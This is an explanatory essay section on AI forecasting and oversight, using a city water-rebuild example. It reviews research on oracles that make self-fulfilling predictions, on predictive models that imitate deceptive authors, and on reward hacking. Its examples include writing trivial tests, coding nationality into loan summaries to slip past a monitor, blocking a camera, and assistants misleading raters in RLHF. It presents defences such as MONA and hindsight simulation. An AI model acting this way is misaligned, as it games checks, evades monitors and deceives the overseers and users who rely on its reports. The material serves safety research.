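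Armstrong suggests estimating how much publication matters by comparing a prediction made on the assumption that nobody will read it with one made without that assumption. In the lenders' example, these would be 0.62 and 0.5. A large gap is a useful warning, but a small gap is less reassuring because, if several forecasts could be self-fulfilling, the comparison reveals only one of them.

### Limiting what the model can answer

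Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the model to a list of answers that its designers consider safe. The list might contain only "plan A" and "plan B". For a longer list, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter answers. The model must also optimize only its reward for the current question, or it could spread a harmful message over several answers.

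Limiting the model to a few possible answers limits the damage an answer can do, but it doesn't remove the incentive to influence events. If the model could tell the lenders only 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, its expected Brier loss would be 0.242 for either 0.3 or 0.7 and 0.25 for the honest 0.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had given no answer. "Which plan is more likely to succeed?" may qualify if one plan is much more likely to succeed than the other. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

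They also consider how to judge a recommendation when there is nothing to compare it with. If an oracle picks a research project to fund, its operators could fund a second project at random and reward the oracle for how much better its choice does than the random one. A national government could do the same with two similar cities, but a council with only one water system could not.

Longer answers bring back the danger that an oracle will send a harmful message. To choose among 1,024 versions of a plan, the council might ask two oracles for half of the answer each, so that each chooses from only 32 options. But the two halves could still combine into a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if someone can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. For a ten-year forecast, that could mean waiting ten years between the two halves.

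### Four designs in a toy world

A toy simulation compares these two designs with two others. Each forecaster predicts a number x between −5 and 5, and its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The prediction affects the outcome, which averages 2x + 2 when x is below −1 and x + 1 when x is between −1 and 1. When x is above 1, the average follows a curve. Predictions of −2 and 4 are fixed points, where the average outcome equals the prediction. Outcomes don't vary around the average when x is below −2.5, and vary more and more as x rises above 1. A prediction of about 2.5 stands for cheating, such as hacking the scoring system, and has a loss of zero.

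| Design | Prediction it settled on | Average loss if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth: chooses from 11 whole numbers | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in the rest | 1 |
| High-bandwidth: chooses from 101 numbers | 2.5 | 0, by cheating |
| Counterfactual: learns from the 10% of rounds that are hidden | 1 | 2 |

The forecaster that ignored its own influence predicted the average of past outcomes, and its loss was higher after it settled than while it was learning. The low-bandwidth forecaster avoided cheating only because 2.5 was not on its list. Its score also did not distinguish −2, which is right on average, from −3, which always produces an outcome of −4.

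The counterfactual forecaster had nothing to gain from cheating, because an answer of 2.5 can't hack anything while it is hidden. It correctly learned that outcomes average 1 when nobody reads a prediction. But outcomes average 2 when people read a prediction of 1, so its published answers would have twice the loss of the low-bandwidth forecaster's. The formulas were designed to produce all these behaviours, so the simulation shows how each design can fail but not how often it would.

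### Ten years unread

A hidden forecast for plan A must stay unread for the full ten years. If the council read it in year three, the forecast could influence the remaining seven years. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the council can't ask a second model either, because the first model might expect people to read the second model's answer and account for the effects of that answer in its own forecast. The council would therefore have to choose its plan without a forecast.

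Someone must also carry out the plan in the hidden rounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors test it when the answer is hidden. The council should toss a coin to choose between the plans in those rounds, to avoid confounding.

If 5 per cent of answers were hidden, collecting 80 scored forecasts would take 1,600 decisions, followed by a ten-year wait. Hiding half the answers would reduce that to 160 decisions, but half the cities would have to choose without a forecast.

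Questions about past events are easier to use, because a new model's answers cannot have influenced those events. But the outcomes may have leaked to the model, and it may recognise old questions and answer them differently from live ones. If the random draw comes after the model has answered, the model cannot tell which answers will count. The council could run real hidden rounds much more easily for milestones a few months away.

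### Objections to counterfactual oracles

Rubi and Johannes, who studied oracles under the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, point out that hiding one oracle's answer does little if people can read another's. Suppose two companies each have a counterfactual oracle, and lenders rely on whichever forecast they can see. If the second oracle publishes q, the first does best in its hidden rounds by answering 0.2 + 0.6q, and the same rule applies to the second when the first publishes. Both can follow this rule only by answering 0.5, the fixed point that hidden rounds were meant to avoid. In the bank example from the previous section, two oracles could settle on either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of a run.

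The companies could use the same random draw, so that both answers are hidden together. This would work for two cooperating companies, but not for forecasters who refuse to take part or are unknown. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a complete solution would require forecasts about a world where oracles cannot exist. They know of no way to train for this, and such a world might be too different from ours for forecasts about it to be useful. The same problem can arise with a single oracle if its users reword a hidden question and ask it again.

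A capable model might work out that some forecasts come true because people believe them, even if training never rewarded such a forecast. Rubi and Johannes note that when no training example shows an answer affecting its outcome, it is unclear what the model will do once its answers can. One reply is that knowing about an opportunity does not give the model a reason to take it. Any hidden answer that gives up accuracy for influence gets a worse score, so training discourages this. A model could avoid the penalty by being accurate only when its answer will be scored, but it would have to recognise those occasions reliably, and its early mistakes would lower its score. This reply is convincing while random hidden rounds continue, but weaker if developers finish training before they release the model, because a capable model may notice the change.

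Training for accuracy also doesn't determine which objective the model learns. Rubi and Johannes describe several that would produce the same answers in training. One model might report its probabilities, while another calculates which report will earn the best score. If forecasts of 80 and 30 per cent would each be accurate once published, the second model would choose 80, because its expected Brier loss is 0.16 instead of 0.21. The first model would have no preference between them. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect the first kind, since the second needs the same probabilities and then an extra calculation that doesn't improve its score in training.

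A model's objective might also extend beyond a single answer. A model with the objective of maximizing its total accuracy over its lifetime might influence people to ask it many easy questions. The objective could also be for past forecasts to look right in hindsight, which would be especially dangerous if the council let the model run the pumps, since it would have ten years to make its forecast come true. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that ordinary training produces a model whose objective covers only the current question, but say that current methods cannot guarantee or test this. They think training is unlikely to produce a model that ignores every effect of its answers.

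### Predictive models without goals

Another approach is to give the forecaster no goal. A language model trained only to continue existing text gets no reward for what its readers do, so it has no direct incentive to influence them. The council might give it the opening of a regulator's report from 2037 on the results of plan A and have it write the rest.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and co-authors, examines how to choose such conditions safely. Its central warning is that asking for a more impressive result means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. Suppose the council asks for the text of a flawless ten-year study of plan A. The model might think there is a 1 per cent chance that a deceptive AI is already writing such documents. If that AI would produce a study this good with probability 0.5, and human engineers with probability 0.02, the chance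 that the AI wrote it is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

The model would then have a one in five chance of imitating a deceptive author, even if it had no goal of deceiving anyone. The paper still argues that conditioning on a good outcome can work much better than just hoping for one, mainly when the model predicts that a dangerous AI probably doesn't exist yet.

The case for this approach is conceptual. It does not show that a model trained to predict text stays free of goals as it becomes more capable, or that it forecasts well under unusual conditions. Confounding is also a problem again, because a report that the city adopted plan A suggests that the city's finances were good.

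### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes a system designed to have no goals. This "Scientist AI" generates theories that explain its data and uses them to calculate the probabilities of answers to questions. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, which is developing the system, contrasts it with today's assistants, which are trained to please people and so learn to choose what they say for its effects.

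Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the theory in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and developers may not reward, rank or select a version of it because of what happened after people read its answers. With this method, which the authors call consequence-invariant training, the Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

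This differs from a counterfactual oracle, which forecasts a world where nobody reads its answer. The Predictor can estimate the effect of publishing any figure, and a separate program, the scaffold, then searches for a fixed point. If there are several, as in the bank example, the scaffold, rather than the model, chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit.

The scaffold can also withhold an answer that would increase the risk of a specified harm too much. It compares the log-odds of the harm, log(p/(1 − p)), with and without publication. Suppose the council names an interruption to supply as the harm. Publishing a forecast of 0.5 makes its probability 0.5, while withholding the forecast leaves it at 0.38. Publication therefore raises the log-odds by about 0.49, so a scaffold with a limit of 0.3 would withhold the forecast.

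The formal test of consequence-invariance swaps futures that looked equally likely beforehand and requires training to treat them alike. In one example, a forecaster's answers influence whether a number moves up or down. The test rules out a forecaster that always steers the number towards 5, because its mirror image would steer towards −5, but permits one that always steers towards 0, because the mirror image of 0 is 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the property is hard to verify from a model's behaviour.

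The design also addresses the human simulator. Its training data would distinguish "the engineers reported that the main is sound" from "the main is sound". To explain why the engineers made the report, the Predictor would have to estimate whether it is true. The council could then ask whether the main is sound instead of what engineers would say. Bengio and colleagues consider this only a partial solution to eliciting latent knowledge, because the Predictor may have beliefs that it cannot express in words.

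They also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained Predictors are grouped by training loss. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million, but nobody can calculate either number in practice.

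They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, harm occurs only if a chatbot's safety monitor makes 100 wrong judgements for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But one mistaken belief could cause all 10,000 errors, in which case R might not be tiny.

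The theorem also offers the council little protection against a single bad forecast, which could be enough to make it adopt the wrong plan. The theorem covers harms that require many errors or very large ones, and it excludes honest mistakes caused by missing data.

The 2026 paper contains proofs and informal arguments but no experiments. It specifies what converting ordinary text into suitable records must achieve, but it doesn't provide a finished method and leaves testing to future work. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* says the organisation is still building the system. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor with partly independent checks, which would be sensible even if the theory proved correct.

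Consequence-invariance would also restrict how the council chooses between models. If it keeps whichever model has the best record on published forecasts, it may favour models whose forecasts were self-fulfilling, even if nobody trained them to make such forecasts. To avoid this, the council would have to compare the models on hidden forecasts or on events that their answers could not have affected.

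## What goes wrong when plans are chosen because their forecasts look good?

Even an honest model whose forecasts influence nobody can lead the council to a disappointing plan. The council picks the plan with the highest forecast, and a forecast can be high by luck. Plans A and B each come in many versions, with different contractors, routes and schedules. Suppose the council asks for forecasts for 100 of them, all of which would really succeed with probability 0.5, and each forecast misses that figure by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors roughly cancel out across the 100 plans. But the largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, so the best-looking plan will have a forecast of about

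0.5 + 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.75

The council gives this plan a 75% chance of success, but the real chance is 50%. If an interruption costs 400 million, as in earlier examples, the council has underestimated its expected loss by 0.25 × 400 million = 100 million.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They show that people who take estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. They add that this may help explain why decision-makers are sceptical of analyses based on such estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses the same mechanism to explain slow checkout queues and second dates that are less exciting than first ones.

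The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post, gives it as about 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 2 for 30. For 1,000 options it is about 3.2, so the highest forecast among the council's plans would be 0.82.

The overestimate is smaller when the plans differ, because the plan with the highest forecast is then often the best one. If three plans had true probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the same forecasting error as before, the council would pick the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimate its chosen plan's probability by about 0.054 on average. The original paper implied only 0.022 because of a simulation mistake, which Smith and Winkler fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

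### Correcting a forecast for luck

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each forecast as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, meaning what the council would expect of such plans before seeing any forecasts. If the true success rates and the errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected forecast is

m + w(v − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here v is the forecast, m is the average success rate of such plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true success rates, and σ is the standard deviation of the forecasting errors. The correction shrinks every forecast towards the average, and shrinks it more when the errors are large.

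The 100 plans in the first example all have the same true success rate, so τ and w are both 0 and the corrected forecast is 0.5. If the rates instead varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, w would be 0.5. The best-looking plan would then have a forecast of about 0.85 and a corrected forecast of about 0.68. Choosing it would still be sensible, because 0.68 is much better than the average plan's 0.5.

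If all the forecasts have errors of the same size, the correction leaves their order unchanged. The order can change when the council understands some plans better than others. Suppose plan A relies on a new pipe material, so its forecast of 0.80 has an error of 0.2, while plan B's forecast of 0.70 has an error of only 0.05. With the same prior, the corrected forecasts are

plan A: 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.56

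plan B: 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.66

A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the problem with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50, and the other nine have unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice.

A forecaster can also make the correction itself, by calibrating its forecasts. The 100 forecasts in the first example were unbiased, since each was as likely to be too high as too low. But they were not calibrated, because plans with a forecast of 0.75 succeeded only half the time. If 75 per cent of such plans succeeded, the council could pick the highest forecast without being disappointed on average. But a model that is calibrated over many kinds of question may be poorly calibrated for 100 versions of one plan. It may be good at telling well-run cities from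 badly run ones, even though the differences between its forecasts for one city are mostly noise.

### Where the correction fails

The correction requires the council to know how much the plans' true success rates differ and how large the forecasting errors are. If the council assumed that the true rates varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 when they didn't vary at all, it would lower the forecast of 0.75 only to 0.70.

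Hierarchical models estimate the variation between plans from the forecasts themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, says that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did an overlapping paper the statistician co-wrote a year later. If the 100 forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1, and errors alone would produce that much variation, the forecasts give no evidence that the plans differ. But the council still needs to know how large the errors are, and repeated answers from the same model would reveal only part of the error.

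The choice of prior is a problem even for companies, which have far more past results from which to estimate one than a city does. Companies test product changes in randomised experiments called A/B tests and launch the changes that look best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the estimated effects of the launched changes are often too high. They also warn that Bayesian corrections may be especially sensitive to the prior after this kind of selection, and propose shrinking each result by its own amount to reduce that sensitivity.

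Rare, large errors are harder to correct. Suppose a model forecasts the chance of success for 1,000 plans, and 990 of its forecasts are exactly right, with none above 0.85. The other ten plans contain a fault that the model cannot recognise, so it gives them 0.95 when their true chance is 0.10. The average error is less than 0.01, but the ten faulty plans rank above all the others. Shrinking every forecast by the same proportion would not change the ranking.

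The council would do better to look for new evidence about whichever plan ranks first. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends examining the most promising options hardest, to try to prove them worse than they look. In the first example, a second forecast with an independent error would average 0.5, however high the first one was. Asking the same model again would not do this, because it would probably repeat most of its mistakes. The council would need a pipe survey or a forecaster with different information.

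### Satisfied residents

Correct forecasts can also favour the wrong plan. Suppose the council defines success as at least 80 per cent of residents saying in 2037 that they are satisfied with their water supply. One version of plan B cuts the repair budget and spends the money on publicity that persuades residents to accept weekly shut-offs as normal. The model correctly gives this plan a 0.95 chance of success and plan A 0.80. Shrinking the forecasts would not help, because neither contains an error.

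This version of plan B changes the people who judge the result, whereas the danger in the SmartVault was that a plan would tamper with the camera. The council can avoid the problem by asking how many hours residents will spend without water. But it may have no such measure for a plan that also changes how people live and what they value. Christiano and colleagues point out that judging the very distant future may require ideas that people don't have yet, for instance about whether an alien form of life matters morally.

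In an appendix to their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues propose asking the AI only local questions and leaving longer-run judgements to people's later selves. They imagine a person who asks what will happen to them over the next 24 hours under each possible action. If the AI locks the door, tomorrow's version of the person is safe and fed. If it doesn't, tomorrow's version has missed a meal. The person picks the version they would rather trust with the next judgement, without trying to work out the long-run consequences.

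The chosen version then picks a successor in the same way. The AI has to predict this choice because the chosen version does not exist yet. After many such choices, the last person in the chain may understand things that nobody understands today. The AI takes the action it predicts this person would like best.

The city council would ask whether, under each plan, residents will have safe water next month and next month's councillors will be well informed and free to change course. Next month's council would ask the same questions about the following month. Only a much later council would judge whether the rebuild had been good for the city.

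The proposal assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open on their behalf. It also assumes that people are content for AI systems to look after their basic needs and mostly wait while they work out what else they want, and that both the AI and the people can reason sensibly about the situation.

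Waiting for wiser judges may do harm, and some decisions can't wait. In the city's case, laying a main along one route uses money and land that a later council might have wanted for another, but delaying the rebuild leaves the old pipes in use.

Christiano and colleagues accept that small mistakes could send the chain off course, but they consider this risk unavoidable because people's everyday choices already affect who they will become. The mistakes would have to be very rare, though. If each daily step had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going permanently wrong, about 31 per cent of chains would go wrong within ten years.

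Picking the successor who seems best could also bring back the optimizer's curse. If the person picked is unusually likely to judge badly, a suggestion in a footnote is to choose a range of possible successors instead of one.

### The paperclip advertisement

An advertisement could defeat this chain of judges without anything looking wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. The marketer designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them.

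The viewer was fed, safe and apparently thinking normally every day for those five years, so each local question gets a reassuring answer. The chain therefore ends with someone who loves paperclips. The AI concludes that a world full of paperclips is a good outcome, so it has no reason to warn the viewer about the advertisement.

Asking more questions would not help, because the method covers only causes that people can understand. It can distinguish living people from a recording of them, but not random influences on a person's thinking from a clever plan that works in a way the person doesn't understand.

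The first defence relies on such advertisements being rare. Before watching, the viewer would have had no strong preference among many possible advertisements. In almost all of the resulting futures, the viewer's later self thinks a world full of paperclips is bad. If 999 of 1,000 later selves reject such a world and one approves, on average they clearly reject it. The AI can use this average without understanding how the advertisement works, or even knowing that it is manipulative.

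The council could apply the same test to the publicity campaign. If the council has no preference among 200 possible campaigns, and residents would accept weekly shut-offs after only one of them, it should not treat their acceptance as a reason to choose that campaign.

But a future can be unusual without anyone having been manipulated. Christiano and colleagues suppose that people stay sane only in air of a certain composition and pressure, and slowly lose their reason in most other kinds. An AI that averaged over many kinds of air would favor the judgments of people who had gone mad. The report therefore treats the average as a default that other arguments can override, such as the argument that one future is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. It is not enough to argue that a future would have happened anyway, because the marketer's advertisement might have been part of that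 future.

The defence also requires the AI to reason about what a marketer might do, including the advertisements the marketer considered but did not use. Christiano and colleagues' earlier doubt about conditional questions applies here too. If the marketer is more capable than the AI, the AI may know only that someone could be trying to influence people. The authors hope such general reasoning would be enough, but say this is far from certain. They call the whole defence their best current guess and say that much more work is needed to find out whether it is viable.

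### Judges from another future

The second defence is for an AI that can get people to like its plan more easily than it can carry out a good one. It separates the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. The judges learn about the other future by asking today's AI what it predicts would happen there.

Suppose residents rate the two plans from 0 to 1, and the version of plan B under consideration includes the publicity campaign.

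| Who judges | Rating of plan A | Rating of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents living under plan A | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Residents living under plan B | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Plan B wins by 0.95 to 0.70 if residents judge only the plan they live under, but plan A wins by 0.50 to 0.30 if they judge only the other plan. The campaign can't raise plan B's rating in the second case, because the people who saw the campaign aren't the ones rating plan B.

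But the campaign could also convince residents that a rebuild would have been a disaster. They might then lower plan A's rating to 0.20, and plan B would win again. To avoid this, the council could use judges from a third future, in which it adopts neither plan and runs no campaign.

Christiano and colleagues think the basic idea can probably work, but they mention other serious complications. In particular, the judges may want different things from anyone who would live in the future they are judging. The appendix reports no experiments, so the case for both defences is entirely conceptual.

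### Explanations that persuade

A model usually explains its forecast as well as giving a number, and the explanation can mislead the council even if the number is the model's real estimate. For example, an explanation of plan A might accurately describe six ways in which new mains resist drought but leave out the city's dependence on its lenders. The council can ask the model for the strongest reasons against the plan and how much each one lowers the forecast.

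The wording of a risk can also affect how serious it seems. If contamination has a probability of 0.01 under plan A and 0.02 under plan B, the model could correctly write either that plan B doubles the risk or that plan B keeps the water safe in 98 per cent of cases. The council should ask for the same figures in the same form for both plans.

Extra decimal places can make a forecast look more reliable than it is. Suppose the model gives plan A 0.687 and plan B 0.652. If each forecast has an independent error of about 0.1, the third decimal place is almost meaningless, and without other information about the plans, the chance that plan A is better is only about 60 per cent.

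If developers reward explanations that lead overseers to approve a plan, they may select for persuasive writing as well as for good plans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive current models can be. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations with a human persuader or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters.

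Three of the experiments measured how far people moved towards a position on a British policy issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. People in a control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI. In the first two experiments, AI persuaders moved people about 13.9 points more than the control conversations did. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's, and 4.1 points smaller after they had practised with a coaching tool. In the third experiment, the canvassers' effect was 5.9 points smaller than the AI's.

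In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it gave. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to about a debater's message length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to roughly the level of the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent.

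People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This should worry a council that receives a long explanation of plan A, because many false claims could be as convincing as many true ones. Checking a few claims may not be enough. If 4 of 37 claims are false and the engineers check five at random, they have a 46 per cent chance of finding a false one.

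Hackenburg and colleagues, however, asked people about policies and donations rather than forecasts, so no later outcome could show who was right. They also did not compare ways of framing a risk or stating a probability. Because they instructed the models to persuade, their results show that models can be persuasive, but not that a model will try to persuade when someone asks it only for a forecast.

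The setting also differed, as the participants were online volunteers in conversations that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI. Councillors would know they were dealing with an AI, and could take weeks to decide and consult engineers. That knowledge may not protect them much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

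The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. But a council may vote within days of reading a forecast, and if it signs a contract for the rebuild, it will still be committed long after the explanation's effect has faded.

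## Can approval based on forecasts keep a long plan safe?

If the council signs one contract for the whole rebuild, it relies on a single ten-year forecast. It could instead use forecasts at each step, either to train a model that will run the plan or to decide whether the plan may continue. A wrong forecast might then do less damage, depending on what it is wrong about.

### Rewarding one step at a time

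Suppose developers use reinforcement learning in a simulated city to train a model to run the rebuild. The model first chooses water meters and later schedules repairs. Engineers score its choice of meters, giving 0.6 to a reliable make and 0.5 to a cheaper one. The later reward depends on what the meters record and how much the model saves on repairs. With reliable meters it is 0.65. The cheaper meters jam when pressure drops, so the model can skip repairs without leaving a trace and earn 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each choice with the rewards that follow it:

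reliable meters: 0.6 + 0.65 = 1.25

cheaper meters: 0.5 + 1 = 1.5

The model therefore learns to buy the meters that jam. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. It is a multi-step hack because it requires both buying the bad meters and skipping the repairs.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for such hacks. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Developers train the model to maximise only the reward for its current step, which is

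immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the plan's prospects, made without seeing what the step led to. In the example, the model now compares only 0.6 with 0.5 and buys the reliable meters. The engineers don't need to know that the other meters jam, as long as they see no special reason to prefer those meters.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current step. The MONA agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about that step.

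### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both methods in the first two.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Across ten training runs of each method, the model trained with MONA did worse on its own tests but better on hidden ones.

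In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the rewarded answer 70 per cent of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about that. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to describe the finances of one nationality more negatively. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in otherwise identical applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

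The third was a grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score by pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, it blocked the camera 0 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures confirm the published contrast but don't come from an independent rerun.

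Agents trained with MONA might have avoided hacks only because they never came across them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train an agent that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop.

However, MONA also discourages good steps whose benefit the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. A council's engineers might likewise reject an unusual but excellent route for a new main.

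For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend monitoring for hacks before resorting to MONA. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes such monitoring at the Chinese company Xiaomi, whose developers audited a model's behaviour during training and gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent, but that figure leaves out any hacks the auditors missed, which are the ones MONA is meant to prevent.

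### Whose foresight?

With MONA, the outcome depends on the overseer's approval, which is a forecast. If the approval is perfect, MONA finds the plan with the highest measured reward. If it reflects how well an expert would do after each step, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

To test the effect of worse foresight, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the camera game. The agent then had to plan more steps ahead to complete the task, which made hacking more likely. Even with large errors, there was still a planning length that gave good results without hacking. But the researchers could see when the agent blocked the camera, whereas a council would have to choose the length without knowing how many steps a hack might take.

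Since the council's engineers cannot foresee the effects of plan A over ten years, they might base their approval on a more capable model's forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can reintroduce the hack. If the overseer of the loan decisions consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the coded summaries and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summaries without understanding the code. The engineers could make the same mistake by asking the model what the meters will show instead of whether taps will run dry.

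Basing approval on results is even riskier. In one version of the loan experiment, a separate model, kept fixed during training, completed each decision, and the result served as the approval. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and these hints influenced the other model's decisions.

Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera game with classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

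### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of the assistants' answers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this can reward misleading advice. People who rate advice before acting on it have to guess its consequences, and the advice influences their guess. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making raters too optimistic.

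An alternative is Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. A real or simulated user acts on the assistant's advice, and a world model, here another language model, simulates what happens next. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers choosing between three products. Each customer needed a particular feature, such as an 8K television, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and evaluators. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a product with the feature scored the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. The table shows results for the assistant Llama-2-7B, and satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1.

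| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After Llama-3.1-70B simulated the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the assistant's own model simulated it | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. For each scenario, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and ten used a version trained with simulated outcomes. Just after deciding, the two groups gave almost equal ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The average real benefit was −0.16 for the immediate-feedback group and 0.43 for the simulated-outcomes group. The regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, were 64 and 23 per cent.

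This is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward bad advice. But the outcome was a simple fact about a product, which is far easier to simulate than ten years of plan A.

Even with simulated outcomes, the assistant could also mislead by omission. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant mentioned a suitable one for $950 but not another for $770. The customer bought the first and learned that it met the requirement, but never found out about the cheaper one. Similarly, a council that saw a simulation of only plan A could approve it without learning that plan B was better.

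The simulation must also run long enough. If the council values each year of good supply at 90 per cent of the year before, with no end date, a four-year simulation would cover only 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, of the total value.

### When the model simulates its own advice

The last row of the table suggests that an assistant's own model can serve as the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors give the assistant no incentive to mislead people if those errors don't depend on what the assistant said. They suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

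Hindsight feedback based on simulated outcomes protects against advice that contradicts the model's knowledge, but not against gaps in that knowledge. Suppose plan A has a 0.65 chance of success and plan B has a 0.55 chance, but the model hasn't learned that tree roots break old pipes, so it estimates plan B's chance at 0.75. It recommends plan B, and because its simulations also show plan B doing better, the feedback rewards the wrong recommendation.

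If training changes the simulator along with the assistant, the model might also earn better feedback by simulating rosier futures. Developers can prevent this by freezing the simulator, but the loan experiment shows that an agent can learn to exploit a frozen model too.

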